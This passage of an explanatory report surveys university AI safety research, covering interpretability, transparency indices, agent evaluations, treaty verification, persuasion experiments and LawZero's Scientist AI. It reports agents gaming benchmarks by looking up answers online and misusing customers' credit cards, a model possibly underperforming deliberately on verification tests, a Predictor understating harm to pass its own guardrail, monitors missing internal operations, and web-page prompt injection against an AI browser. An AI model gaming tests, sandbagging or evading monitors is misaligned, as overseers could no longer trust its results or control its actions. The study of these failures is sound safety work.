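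NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B among the available models and reports links with more than 100 universities and labs. Access is free, but the service needs money for as long as people use it. In *AI Action Plan RFI*, Bau and his co-authors asked the US government for sustained funding.

Bau's own lab has moved from studying single facts to studying the procedures models use. In a 2026 conference paper, Arnab Sen Sharma and others studied how models respond to requests such as finding the fruit in a list. They found a small set of attention components, which they call filter heads, that represent the condition an item must meet. Moving this representation into a different prompt made the model apply the same condition to a new list, even in another language.

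When the question came before the list, the model used a second strategy, checking each item as it read it and storing the result with that item. A monitor of the model's internal activity that watched only the filter heads could therefore miss the same operation when the prompt changed.

Another paper from the lab for the same conference, led by Nikhil Prakash, examined how models track what characters in a story believe. The model gives each character, object and state a marker, then refers back to these markers to work out what a character could have seen. A system would need some such ability both to deceive people effectively and to explain things clearly, so finding the mechanism doesn't show how a model will use it.

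The lab also trains people from outside computer science. In a spring 2026 course at Northeastern, doctoral students from other fields worked in teams with computer scientists to study how models represent concepts from those fields (Northeastern University, 2026).

NDIF works only with open-weight models. Companies rarely give outsiders access to the internal activity of the closed models that most people use, so university researchers mostly have to study those models from the outside.

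## Measuring and rating AI systems in use at Stanford, MIT and Princeton

Researchers can study a closed model from outside by recording what its developer has published about it and how it behaves after release. This teaches them about products people actually use, but gives them much less control than a laboratory experiment. The Cambridge team that trained the CoinRun agent could move the coin and see what changed, whereas someone studying a commercial chatbot can't alter its training in this way. Gaps in the public record are also hard to interpret, since a company that has published no safety tests may have run none or kept the results private.

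### Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) is part of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that developers can adapt to many products. In October 2023 the centre began rating the transparency of the companies that make these models. Researchers at MIT and Princeton also work on the ratings. Rishi Bommasani, who works on the social effects of AI at the centre, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that companies were becoming less transparent.

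The team checks each company and its most important model against 100 indicators and awards one point for each satisfactory disclosure. In the latest edition, 34 indicators concern the data, computing and other resources used to build the model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use. One covers how much computing the final training run took, and another covers whether the company reports major cases of misuse.

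To produce the latest scores, published in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 companies to report on all 100 indicators, and seven agreed. For six others, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, the researchers compiled the reports themselves from public documents. An AI agent helped them search. On average, it found information that people had missed on 13 indicators per company, but overlooked information they had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so the researchers had to check its findings.

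Two researchers then scored each indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. The high rate of agreement means that they applied their rules consistently, but they were judging whether a company had said enough, not whether its disclosures were true. Companies had a week to make an initial response, and their corrections and new disclosures raised the average score by nearly 10 points.

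| Edition | Developers scored | Average score | Range | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12–54 | Researchers' search of public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33–85 | Reports from all 14 developers |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 14–95 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' search for six |

### Comparing the three editions

The indicators stayed the same between 2023 and 2024, but the source of the information changed. Some of the rise in scores could therefore reflect information that was already public in 2023 but the researchers had missed. However, much of the information was new. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The eight developers in both editions gained an average of 19 points,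 though OpenAI gained only one.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because both the indicators and the list of companies changed. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and many of the others became stricter. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell six points, from about 55 to 49. The other 11 points of the 17-point fall came from the change in the list, since the four companies scored for the first time averaged only 21.5.

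Even the six-point fall reflects both stricter rules and greater secrecy, so changes in particular disclosures are better evidence of secrecy. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Meta, whose score fell by 29 points, published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

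IBM's score, by contrast, rose from 64 to 95, the highest in any edition. Wan and colleagues conclude that openness depends largely on a company's own choices. But some companies may have more to lose from openness than others. IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite model at only $10 million, while Google said that details of its computing could reveal trade secrets to competitors.

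### Whether the scores reward paperwork

A company earns points for publishing information about its model, whatever the information shows, so a high score is not evidence that the model is safe. IBM, for example, got a point for publishing its risk evaluation and would have got the same point if the results had been worse.

Many indicators, such as the amount of water used in training, also have little to do with safety. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, scored 72 in 2025, more than twice OpenAI's 35. But on the ten indicators about risks and measures to reduce them, OpenAI earned seven points and Writer four. Writer did better overall mainly because it disclosed far more about its computing, its data and how customers use its model.

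The researchers accept part of this criticism. In earlier editions they awarded points for disclosures that weren't useful, such as a statement that a language model was capable of "text generation". Under the 2025 rules, they ask which abilities the developer specifically trained the model to have. A company that says outsiders can repeat its evaluation must now publish the code and prompts. Only IBM did so for its risk evaluation. Four of the 13 companies tested for risks before release and published the results at the time, and three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked.

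Stricter rules give companies less credit for empty statements, but companies still have an incentive to write for the scorer. The researchers gave companies sample answers in 2025, and nearly all of IBM's disclosures followed the same format. The researchers' broader defence is that transparency serves other ends, including reducing harm. This is a good argument for the indicators on risks and safeguards, because outsiders can't check a safety claim without evidence. It is a weaker argument for the total score, which is of little use to readers interested in safety.

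### The AI Agent Index and the AI Risk Repository

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a similar exercise for AI agents. Leon Staufer is at Cambridge, and one of the two senior researchers is Stephen Casper of MIT, where he also worked on latent adversarial training. The team narrowed 95 candidates to 30 widely used products that could carry out general tasks with little supervision, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio.

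The researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, using public documents and correspondence with developers. A second person reviewed every entry. They did not test the agents, and they gave no overall score. The results describe the products as they stood at the end of 2025:

- Only five of the 30 agents (17%) had published results from the developer's own safety tests.
- Three (10%) had documented testing by an outside party.
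- Four had a safety document about the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it.
- Nine had published results on tests of what the agent could do.

Testing an agent's underlying model isn't enough, because the agent also has tools, a memory and permission to act. Nearly all the agents rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the company selling the agent often controls only part of the system. For example, businesses that build agents on HubSpot's platform can't inspect the model, and HubSpot can't foresee everything they will use it for.

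Four autonomous agents also had no documented way for users to stop them. Perplexity's Comet, an AI web browser, operated with very little supervision, but the researchers found no safety evaluation of it. Security researchers had already found that attackers could give it commands through web pages, the same weakness that the AgentDojo researchers tested in Zurich.

The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* accuses developers of withholding evidence about safety practices. This claim is slightly stronger than the data support, since some developers may have had no evidence to withhold. The researchers also say Chinese companies may follow safety practices they don't document publicly. All the companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

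MIT also keeps a catalogue of the harms that such testing might look for. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, searched for existing classifications of AI risks and combined them in a public database. The first version contained 777 risks from 43 earlier documents. The researchers recorded whether a person or an AI system caused each risk, whether the harm was intended, and whether it arose before or after release. They also sorted the risks into seven subject areas, such as misinformation, misuse and AI system failures.

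The database helps people find risks they might have overlooked. The number of entries is a poor measure of the danger, because several documents may describe the same risk, and a risk that many people write about may still be unlikely. The project has since added the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*, which lists more than 2,200 possible remedies from 47 documents, sorted by criteria such as who should act and at what stage.

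### Testing the tests at Stanford and Princeton

CRFM also runs models itself through HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which it launched in 2022 by putting 30 models through a common set of tests. Developers had often reported results on different tests, which made their models hard to compare. HELM measured accuracy, robustness, bias and toxic language, among other qualities. The centre later added more collections of tests, including HELM Safety in 2024. Percy Liang, who led the original project, also co-founded an AI company, Together AI.

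Agents are harder to compare than language models because an agent's score depends on the model, the software that connects it to its tools, and the program that runs the test. A bug in any of them can change the result. Cost also matters when comparing agents. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and others at Princeton found that simple methods, such as rerunning a model when its code failed, could match the scores of elaborate agents on a programming test for much less money.

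For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues built shared software to run such tests in the same way for every agent. It ran hundreds of tests at once, which cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. The researchers used it to test nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 attempts at tasks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The attempts cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each.

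They also published the agents' logs, which record each step an agent took. A benchmark usually records only whether the agent reached the expected result. The researchers used a language model to help read the logs and found that some agents had searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. An agent could score well this way without the ability the benchmark was supposed to measure. In flight-booking tasks, some agents misused customers' credit cards, a mistake that would be costly in real use even if the agent did well overall.

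A related problem is that a model may have seen the test questions during training. Companies could help outsiders judge this by reporting how much their training data overlapped with their tests, but none of the 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index did so adequately.

### Formal guarantees for aircraft

Researchers at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which is separate from CRFM, try to prove that systems such as aircraft and cars cannot fail in particular ways. In 2017, the year before the centre opened, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, Mykel Kochenderfer and others published Reluplex, a method for checking a neural network's output across a whole range of inputs at once.

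They applied it to experimental networks for a drone's collision-avoidance system. Each network took in measurements such as the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft, then gave one of five pieces of advice, ranging from "clear of conflict" to a sharp turn. They proved, among other properties, that the network would never give the advice "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within set limits on distance and speed.

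The proof covers every encounter within the limits, including any dangerous one that a million simulations could miss. But it covers only the network, so the drone could still crash if a faulty sensor reported the wrong distance. The networks also had only 300 artificial neurons each, and the researchers could define dangerous advice in numbers, which nobody can do for a chatbot's harmful answers.

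### Effects on companies and regulators

Face recognition is the clearest case of companies responding to a university's measurements. Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru tested systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii in 2017, and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test a year later, all three companies had reduced the differences considerably, as Bommasani and colleagues recount. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't covered, had differences about as large as those found in 2017. The comparison suggests that public testing prompted the improvement, since a general advance in the technology should have helped all five companies.

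The Transparency Index has also changed what companies disclose. In 2024, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer earned about half of their points for newly disclosed information. Of 16 companies that had promised the US government that they would protect their models from theft, 11 had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024, according to an earlier study that Wan and colleagues cite. Eight of the 13 companies in the index's 2025 edition described their security measures, some for the first time.

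The evidence of influence on regulators is weaker. Wan and colleagues say the European Union's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress incorporated the Index, but this is their own account, and they don't identify which provisions came from it. Bommasani also helped write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so the researchers' expertise may have mattered as much as the scores.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. Legal requirements may be more effective than requests. The AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, which has been among the subjects they were most secretive about in every edition. The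 researchers matched their new indicators to the EU's template for these summaries, so later editions could measure whether companies disclose more when the law requires it.

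## Policy and social research at Oxford, Cambridge and other governance centres

Governance researchers study the laws, institutions and international agreements that could make AI safer, and most of this work doesn't require GPUs. For example, a law that makes AI companies publish information raises the questions of who should check the information and what should happen to a company that refuses to publish it.

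### How governance research works

Policy and social researchers often start with documents, comparing laws or checking what companies promise in their safety policies. Legal scholars also ask how courts would apply existing rules to new cases. Amelie Berz, a doctoral student in law at Oxford, is studying who should be liable for harm from high-performing AI. Interviews can explain why officials or engineers made a decision, if they are willing to talk. Forecasters estimate what AI will be able to do and when, so that governments can prepare, but nobody can check a forecast until the date arrives.

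Historical comparison can show which earlier arms-control problem AI resembles. Early twentieth-century naval treaties needed no inspectors because governments thought it impossible to hide a fleet under construction. Missiles were easier to hide, and new ways of checking them helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible. AI is closer to the missile case because satellites can show a rival's data centre but not what its computers are doing.

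Sociotechnical researchers study an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it, because testing the system alone can miss some harms. For example, a program that reads X-rays accurately in a laboratory could still harm patients if busy doctors stopped checking its output for mistakes.

### Oxford

Robert Trager, who studies international relations, and Michael Osborne, who works on machine learning, direct the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It listed 61 people in 2026, but about 50 were affiliates, visiting fellows or advisers, including 14 doctoral students. Fazl Barez leads its technical work. Its international research concerns sharing AI's benefits, reducing AI's risks and preventing war. In 2026 it held a meeting in New Delhi before India's AI summit. It also published *Open problems in frontier AI risk management* that year, by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues.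 The paper has 29 authors, including researchers at MIT and Berkeley.

The Institute for Ethics in AI opened in 2021 and has more philosophers and lawyers. The philosopher Edward Harcourt became its interim director for a 12-month term. Its *Institute team* page lists nine senior academics, six postdocs and ten doctoral students. Carissa Véliz works on privacy, Ignacio Cofone on how the law should treat harms that aren't physical or financial, and David Storrs-Fox on who is responsible when people and AI agents act as a group.

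Oxford's technical researchers work in several departments, including engineering, where Osborne is based. In computer science, Nigel Shadbolt heads a group on human-centred AI, and Yarin Gal's group studies how models can estimate their own uncertainty. In 2024 Gal and his colleagues published a method for detecting invented answers by asking a model the same question several times and checking whether the answers differ in meaning. Trager is also a principal investigator at the Technical Safety & Governance Lab, whose 2026 talks included one on how language models produce harmful responses.

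### Cambridge

Cambridge's two main governance centres belong to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which had 53 staff, including 27 academics, across three centres in 2026. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) opened in 2016. Rachel Adams is its executive director and Stephen Cave its academic director (Institute for Technology and Humanity, *Dr Rachel Adams*). CFI studies subjects including discrimination, automated warfare, consciousness and the effects of AI on democracy.

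The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studies dangers, including AI, that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who works on nuclear war, climate change and whether AI weakens people's ability to manage catastrophic risks, has directed it since March 2025. CSER and CFI jointly run the AI: Futures and Responsibility programme. Its director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, leads governance projects with researchers in China, according to CSAP's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*.

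The separate Cambridge Machine Learning Group, in the engineering department, has about 40 researchers, according to its *PhD positions in Advanced Machine Learning at Cambridge*. Its academics include Carl Rasmussen, Richard Turner and Adrian Weller. Most of its topics are general methods, such as causal inference and reinforcement learning, but it also studies fairness and interpretability. David Krueger, who worked on the goal misgeneralisation study, is a former member.

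### Verifying an international agreement on AI

Chips and data centres may be the best targets for policies to reduce AI risks, according to a report that Cambridge publicised in *Aim policies at 'hardware' to ensure AI safety, say experts*. Unlike data and algorithms, chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) asked whether countries could use this fact to check one another's compliance with AI agreements.

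The researchers, led from Oxford, reviewed earlier work and held informal discussions across several disciplines, including cryptography and international relations. They deliberately made difficult assumptions: that developers could spread training across many small data centres, that better algorithms could quickly make the same chips more useful, and that armed forces would use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover. The table gives their judgement of six possible agreements.

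| Agreement | Could countries verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
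| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Data centres are the most interesting case. Suppose a treaty bans training AI models on certain dangerous data. Country A wants to prove that it is obeying the ban, but doesn't want country B to see its models. The proposed system would work roughly as follows:

1. Both countries inspect the hardware in A's data centre and then monitor it continuously.
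2. While the data centre is running, trusted hardware produces cryptographic commitments to the code and data it uses. A commitment is a short string that reveals nothing about the data but lets a computer confirm later that nobody has changed it.
3. A sends the code and data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that the two countries built together. Computers there check that they match the commitments.
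4. The neutral centre runs tests for banned activity, including some that B has kept secret from A. It releases only the results.

Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce the commitments. Another option is to add new devices to the network equipment. These devices might take only a few months to design, build and install. New features in the AI chips would take years to reach enough data centres and might need help from manufacturers such as Nvidia and Huawei.

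Nobody has built the whole system, so the five-year predictions are expert judgements. Harack and colleagues say the network option still raises many questions about cost and difficulty at scale. A country might run a secret data centre, which other countries would have to find through satellites or spying. Gaming chips are another gap, since the best are nearly as powerful as AI chips. Even a perfect record of the computing might not be enough if a model could deliberately do badly on the tests.

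The study makes a good case that secrecy alone need not rule out a treaty. It gives much less reason to expect one, because countries would have to agree on the rules and pay for the system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) addresses the same problem with six overlapping layers of checks, which is sensible when any one of them might fail.

### How chatbots change political opinions

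Researchers can test some social effects of AI directly. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues at Oxford, the British government's AI Security Institute and other institutions ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements, discussed an issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them, and then rated the statements again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

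GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.9 percentage points (41%) more in conversation than with a 200-word message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversation remained.

Using people's personal information to persuade them, which many fear AI will do, added only about 0.4 points on average. Training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, while the researchers estimate that using ten times as much computing to train a model would add 1.6 points. They also built a second model to predict which of at least 12 replies would be most persuasive. With its help, a small open-weight model rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot.

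The most persuasive strategy was to give people a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence changed opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. But much of the information was wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims may not have been what persuaded people, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

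The study randomly assigned models and instructions, so it provides strong evidence about what happened in the experiments but weaker evidence about elections. The participants were paid volunteers who talked for nine minutes on average, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would choose to discuss politics for that long in ordinary life. In a real campaign, people would also hear from the other side. Another language model did most of the fact-checking, though its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings.

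A month-long trial from some of the same institutions studied a slower effect. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. They made the chatbot warmer or colder by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Yet people who used the warmer versions reported about 6 points more sadness when the conversations ended.

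Four weeks of conversation had no detectable benefit for participants' mental and social health. The results suggest that a company that trains a chatbot on users' first impressions will overestimate how much users will like it later. But much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so a longer trial would be needed to tell whether attachment keeps growing.

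### Centres elsewhere

Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity turns general principles into instructions that companies can use. Its AI Security Initiative, founded by Jessica Newman, has published a guide to managing the risks of general-purpose AI, adapted from a voluntary framework by NIST, the US standards agency. Stanford HAI publishes the AI Index, a yearly collection of data on AI research, investment and regulation, and runs courses on AI for congressional staff. Officials can use such work immediately, though it may be less original than a new theory.

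Adams also heads the Global Centre on AI Governance, a research organisation she founded before joining Cambridge. One of its projects, the African Observatory on Responsible AI, studies policy and trains people across Africa. Adams was a lead drafter of the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, according to AI4D's *Rachel Adams*. Drafting an official document is an unusually direct way to influence policy, though it doesn't show which research shaped the text.

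### From a Cambridge report to European law

Universities often describe their influence on policy in general terms. Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions* mentions that affiliates of its initiative have held senior posts at the EU's AI Office and the British AI institute. These posts gave them an opportunity to influence policy, but showing that they did would require identifying a decision they changed.

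In 2018 researchers from Cambridge, Oxford, OpenAI and elsewhere published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which warned that AI could make attacks cheaper and more effective. In 2019 Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin of Cambridge used the report to recommend safeguards to the European Commission's expert group on AI, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Safety security and risk*. That April the expert group published ethics guidelines, whose seven requirements include technical robustness and safety. The EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to these guidelines in its introductory text.

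The submission drew on the report, and the Act names the guidelines, but it is doubtful whether the submission influenced the guidelines. The expert group's December 2018 draft had already listed robustness and safety, so the group didn't need the submission to think of them. The submission might have changed the details, but proving that would take a comparison of drafts or an account from somebody who was there. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* calls the 2018 report influential, which may be true, but this case shows only that the report's ideas reached the expert group.

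### Present harms and extreme risks

Researchers disagree about which harms deserve most attention. Birkbeck's *AI Containment Research Group* describes a common complaint that focusing on remote, extreme risks obscures more immediate dangers such as disinformation, bias and loss of privacy. The best argument for prioritising present harms is that they already have victims. Researchers can measure the damage, test a remedy and identify the company responsible, as they did in the studies of face recognition. Predictions about future systems are much harder to check, and politicians have limited time.

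Researchers who study extreme risks reply that even a small chance of human extinction would justify a lot of work, because nobody could learn from it and do better next time. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. His estimate is a personal judgement, and other researchers think it is far too high. But the argument for starting early doesn't depend on the exact figure. If countries need five years to build a system for verifying a treaty, they have to start before the danger is obvious.

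The claim that concern about existential risk distracts from immediate harms can be partly tested. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich reported survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the distraction argument as it applies to the public. It doesn't show whether funders and governments, which have to divide a budget, neglect present harms.

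Several researchers have tried to bring the two sides together. In 2019 Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that near-term and long-term problems overlap, so work on one can help with the other. A year later, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone pointed out that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions: how capable the AI is, when its effects will occur, how certain they are and how extreme they would be. For example, a harm could be immediate and extreme, or distant but fairly certain.

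The trial of warmer chatbots is an example of this overlap. It used a technique from interpretability to investigate a problem that people may already have, though many researchers study interpretability because they worry about powerful future systems. A third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. But the division persists in official work. For the 2026 edition of their international report on AI safety, Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to focus on risks from the most capable systems.

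## Expert assessment, public statements and the Canadian groups

Canada's main AI safety groups are in Montreal, where Yoshua Bengio works, and Toronto, where Geoffrey Hinton works. The two shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computing, with Yann LeCun for their research on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. Bengio and Hinton now warn that AI could be catastrophic, and governments and journalists ask them what it will do next as well as how it works.

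### Montreal and Toronto

Mila, Quebec's AI institute, says it grew out of a collaboration between the University of Montreal and McGill University. Much of its research, such as its work on medical imaging, is unrelated to safety. Bengio founded Mila and is now its scientific adviser and a professor at the University of Montreal.

David Krueger, who helped define goal misgeneralisation while at Cambridge, is an assistant professor in Montreal. His research aims to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI and covers language models, AI agents and the manipulation of people by algorithms, according to CIFAR's *David Krueger*. In 2025, he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that wants to stop or slow AI progress and considers most current safety research unlikely to be enough if alignment proves hard. He is on leave in 2026.

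In Toronto, many safety researchers belong to both the university and the Vector Institute, a separate AI research institute:

- Roger Grosse studies how training data shapes a model's behaviour. In 2023 he and colleagues at Anthropic estimated which training examples had most influenced particular answers from models with up to 52 billion parameters.
- David Duvenaud studies how people could keep their influence in a world where AI does most of the work. He once led a team at Anthropic that tested models' alignment, according to LawZero's *David Duvenaud*.
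- Nicolas Papernot works on security and privacy, and holds posts in engineering, computer science and law, according to Papernot, in *Nicolas Papernot*.
- Zhijing Jin uses game theory to look for provable limits on misbehaviour when several AI agents work together, as described by Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. Her Jinesis AI Lab has more than 50 active members, including undergraduates and researchers abroad.

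The university's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which Duvenaud co-directs, brings such researchers together with lawyers, philosophers and social scientists. Twenty of its researchers contributed to nine recommendations to the Canadian government on AI transparency, according to the institute's *WHAT'S HAPPENING*. Papernot wants universities to test powerful models for cybersecurity threats before companies release them. In 2026 he and his colleagues showed that attackers could use free AI models to build a computer worm able to target any online device, according to the institute.

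### LawZero and the Scientist AI

Bengio turned to safety research in 2023 and launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 with more than 15 researchers. Mila housed the project while it was starting up and is now its operating partner (LawZero, 2025). Many of LawZero's researchers have ties to Mila (Soltys, 2026). Canada and Germany have committed up to C$300 million to LawZero. The money will help pay for an office in Berlin and computing in Canada (LawZero, 2026). LawZero chose to be a nonprofit partly to protect itself from government pressure, but resisting that pressure will be harder now that governments are paying for so much of its work.

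LawZero is trying to build a "Scientist AI" that predicts what will happen without wanting anything to happen. Bengio's team thinks that current models may pick up human drives by imitating people's writing, and that training on people's approval then rewards them for influencing their users. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a mathematical case that a different kind of training would avoid this. Their co-authors include Michael Cohen of the Berkeley centre. The system would work in three stages:

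1. Software sorts the training data into facts and claims. Measurements, proven theorems and the output of computer code count as facts. Everything else becomes a record that a particular person said something. A forecast of global warming, for example, enters the data as a claim, and the system has to work out how likely it is to be true, as LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains.
2. A model called the Predictor learns to estimate P(y | x), the probability that statement y is true given information x. Training rewards it for explaining the data and never for what happens after somebody reads its answers.
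3. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail asks the Predictor how much the answer would increase the risk of a specified harm, and withholds it if the increase is too large.

The guardrail measures the increase in log-odds. If p₁ is the probability of harm after answering and p₀ the probability after staying silent, it withholds the answer when

log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

where α is a limit that the designers choose. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the system stays silent and 1% if it answers. The difference is about 2.3, so a limit of 1 would block the answer.

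Because the Predictor supplies the guardrail's estimates, a Predictor that consistently understated harm could get its own dangerous answers approved. The paper's main theorem states that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce such a Predictor. To cause serious harm, such a Predictor would have to understate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. As a simplified example, if a disaster required 20 such errors, each with an independent 10% chance of happening by accident, the chance of all 20 would be 0.1²⁰, or one in 100 billion billion.

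Real errors may not be independent, since a single tendency to play down danger could produce all 20. The theorem therefore assumes that such patterns are rare among the possible Predictors when training starts, and that training doesn't push towards them. The second assumption is plausible if training ignores the consequences of answers, but the first is harder to check in a large neural network.

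The theorem also compares the Predictor with an ideal reasoner who has seen the same data. If the data contained no evidence of some hazard, both would miss it, and this would not count as a failure under the theorem. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse either. Bengio and colleagues state what the sorting software must do but don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the Predictor alone, but the theorem doesn't show that agents built around it are safe. Customers want AI that acts, and LawZero is now working on such agents. Some critics also think frontier labs are moving so fast that the Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter.

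### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, the European Union and the United Nations, nominate members of its advisory panel. The 2026 edition does not list the United States among them. The panel comments on drafts, but a separate team of writers has full control of the text. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila organise the work.

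The 2026 edition names 33 writers besides Bengio, and 14 of them give a university as their affiliation. Seventeen of the 24 senior advisers, who include Hinton, Stuart Russell and Vincent Conitzer, also give one. These counts exclude people listed under institutes such as Mila and ELLIS Tübingen, who often hold university posts too. The list gives only one employer for most people, so it omits second jobs such as Atoosa Kasirzadeh's at Google DeepMind.

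Outside specialists read early drafts. The panel, the senior advisers, civil society groups and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then comment on a combined version. The writers use the comments they think appropriate. Bengio and colleagues don't describe a vote or a procedure for publishing a dissent, and they warn that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including the chair. They mostly present disagreement as a range of possibilities. For example, they consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will stall, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically. This makes the uncertainty clear, but readers can't tell how many of the experts favoured each possibility.

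The 2026 edition reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It also reports that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That second finding was soon out of date, because by the end of 2026 agents were often completing tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

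The report makes no policy recommendations, but its chair, Bengio, does. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks yet have no convincing technical solutions (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). He spoke for himself rather than for the report's many contributors.

### Open letters and resignations

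In March 2023 over 1,000 experts, including Bengio, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI research, according to Fortune (2023). That May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, which Krueger had first proposed, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% or at 50% could all sign it.

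Hinton had left Google earlier that month after working there part-time for a decade. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, and added that Google had acted responsibly. Giving up a job to speak freely is good evidence that he was sincere, though it isn't evidence that his warnings were right.

By January 2026 Bengio had become more optimistic because he thought the Scientist AI could work, according to Fortune (2026). In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. In an open letter on 8 October, Bengio (2026) asked researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. He argued that safety teams there weren't slowing a dangerous race, and that their work sometimes conflicted with releasing the next model.

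He conceded that staff at the labs have far more information and resources than outsiders, which is the best reason for them to stay. The companies might also become less careful if their most cautious people left. Bengio has an interest in the matter too, because the letter invites readers to join LawZero and similar organisations. He is open about this, and it doesn't make his argument wrong.

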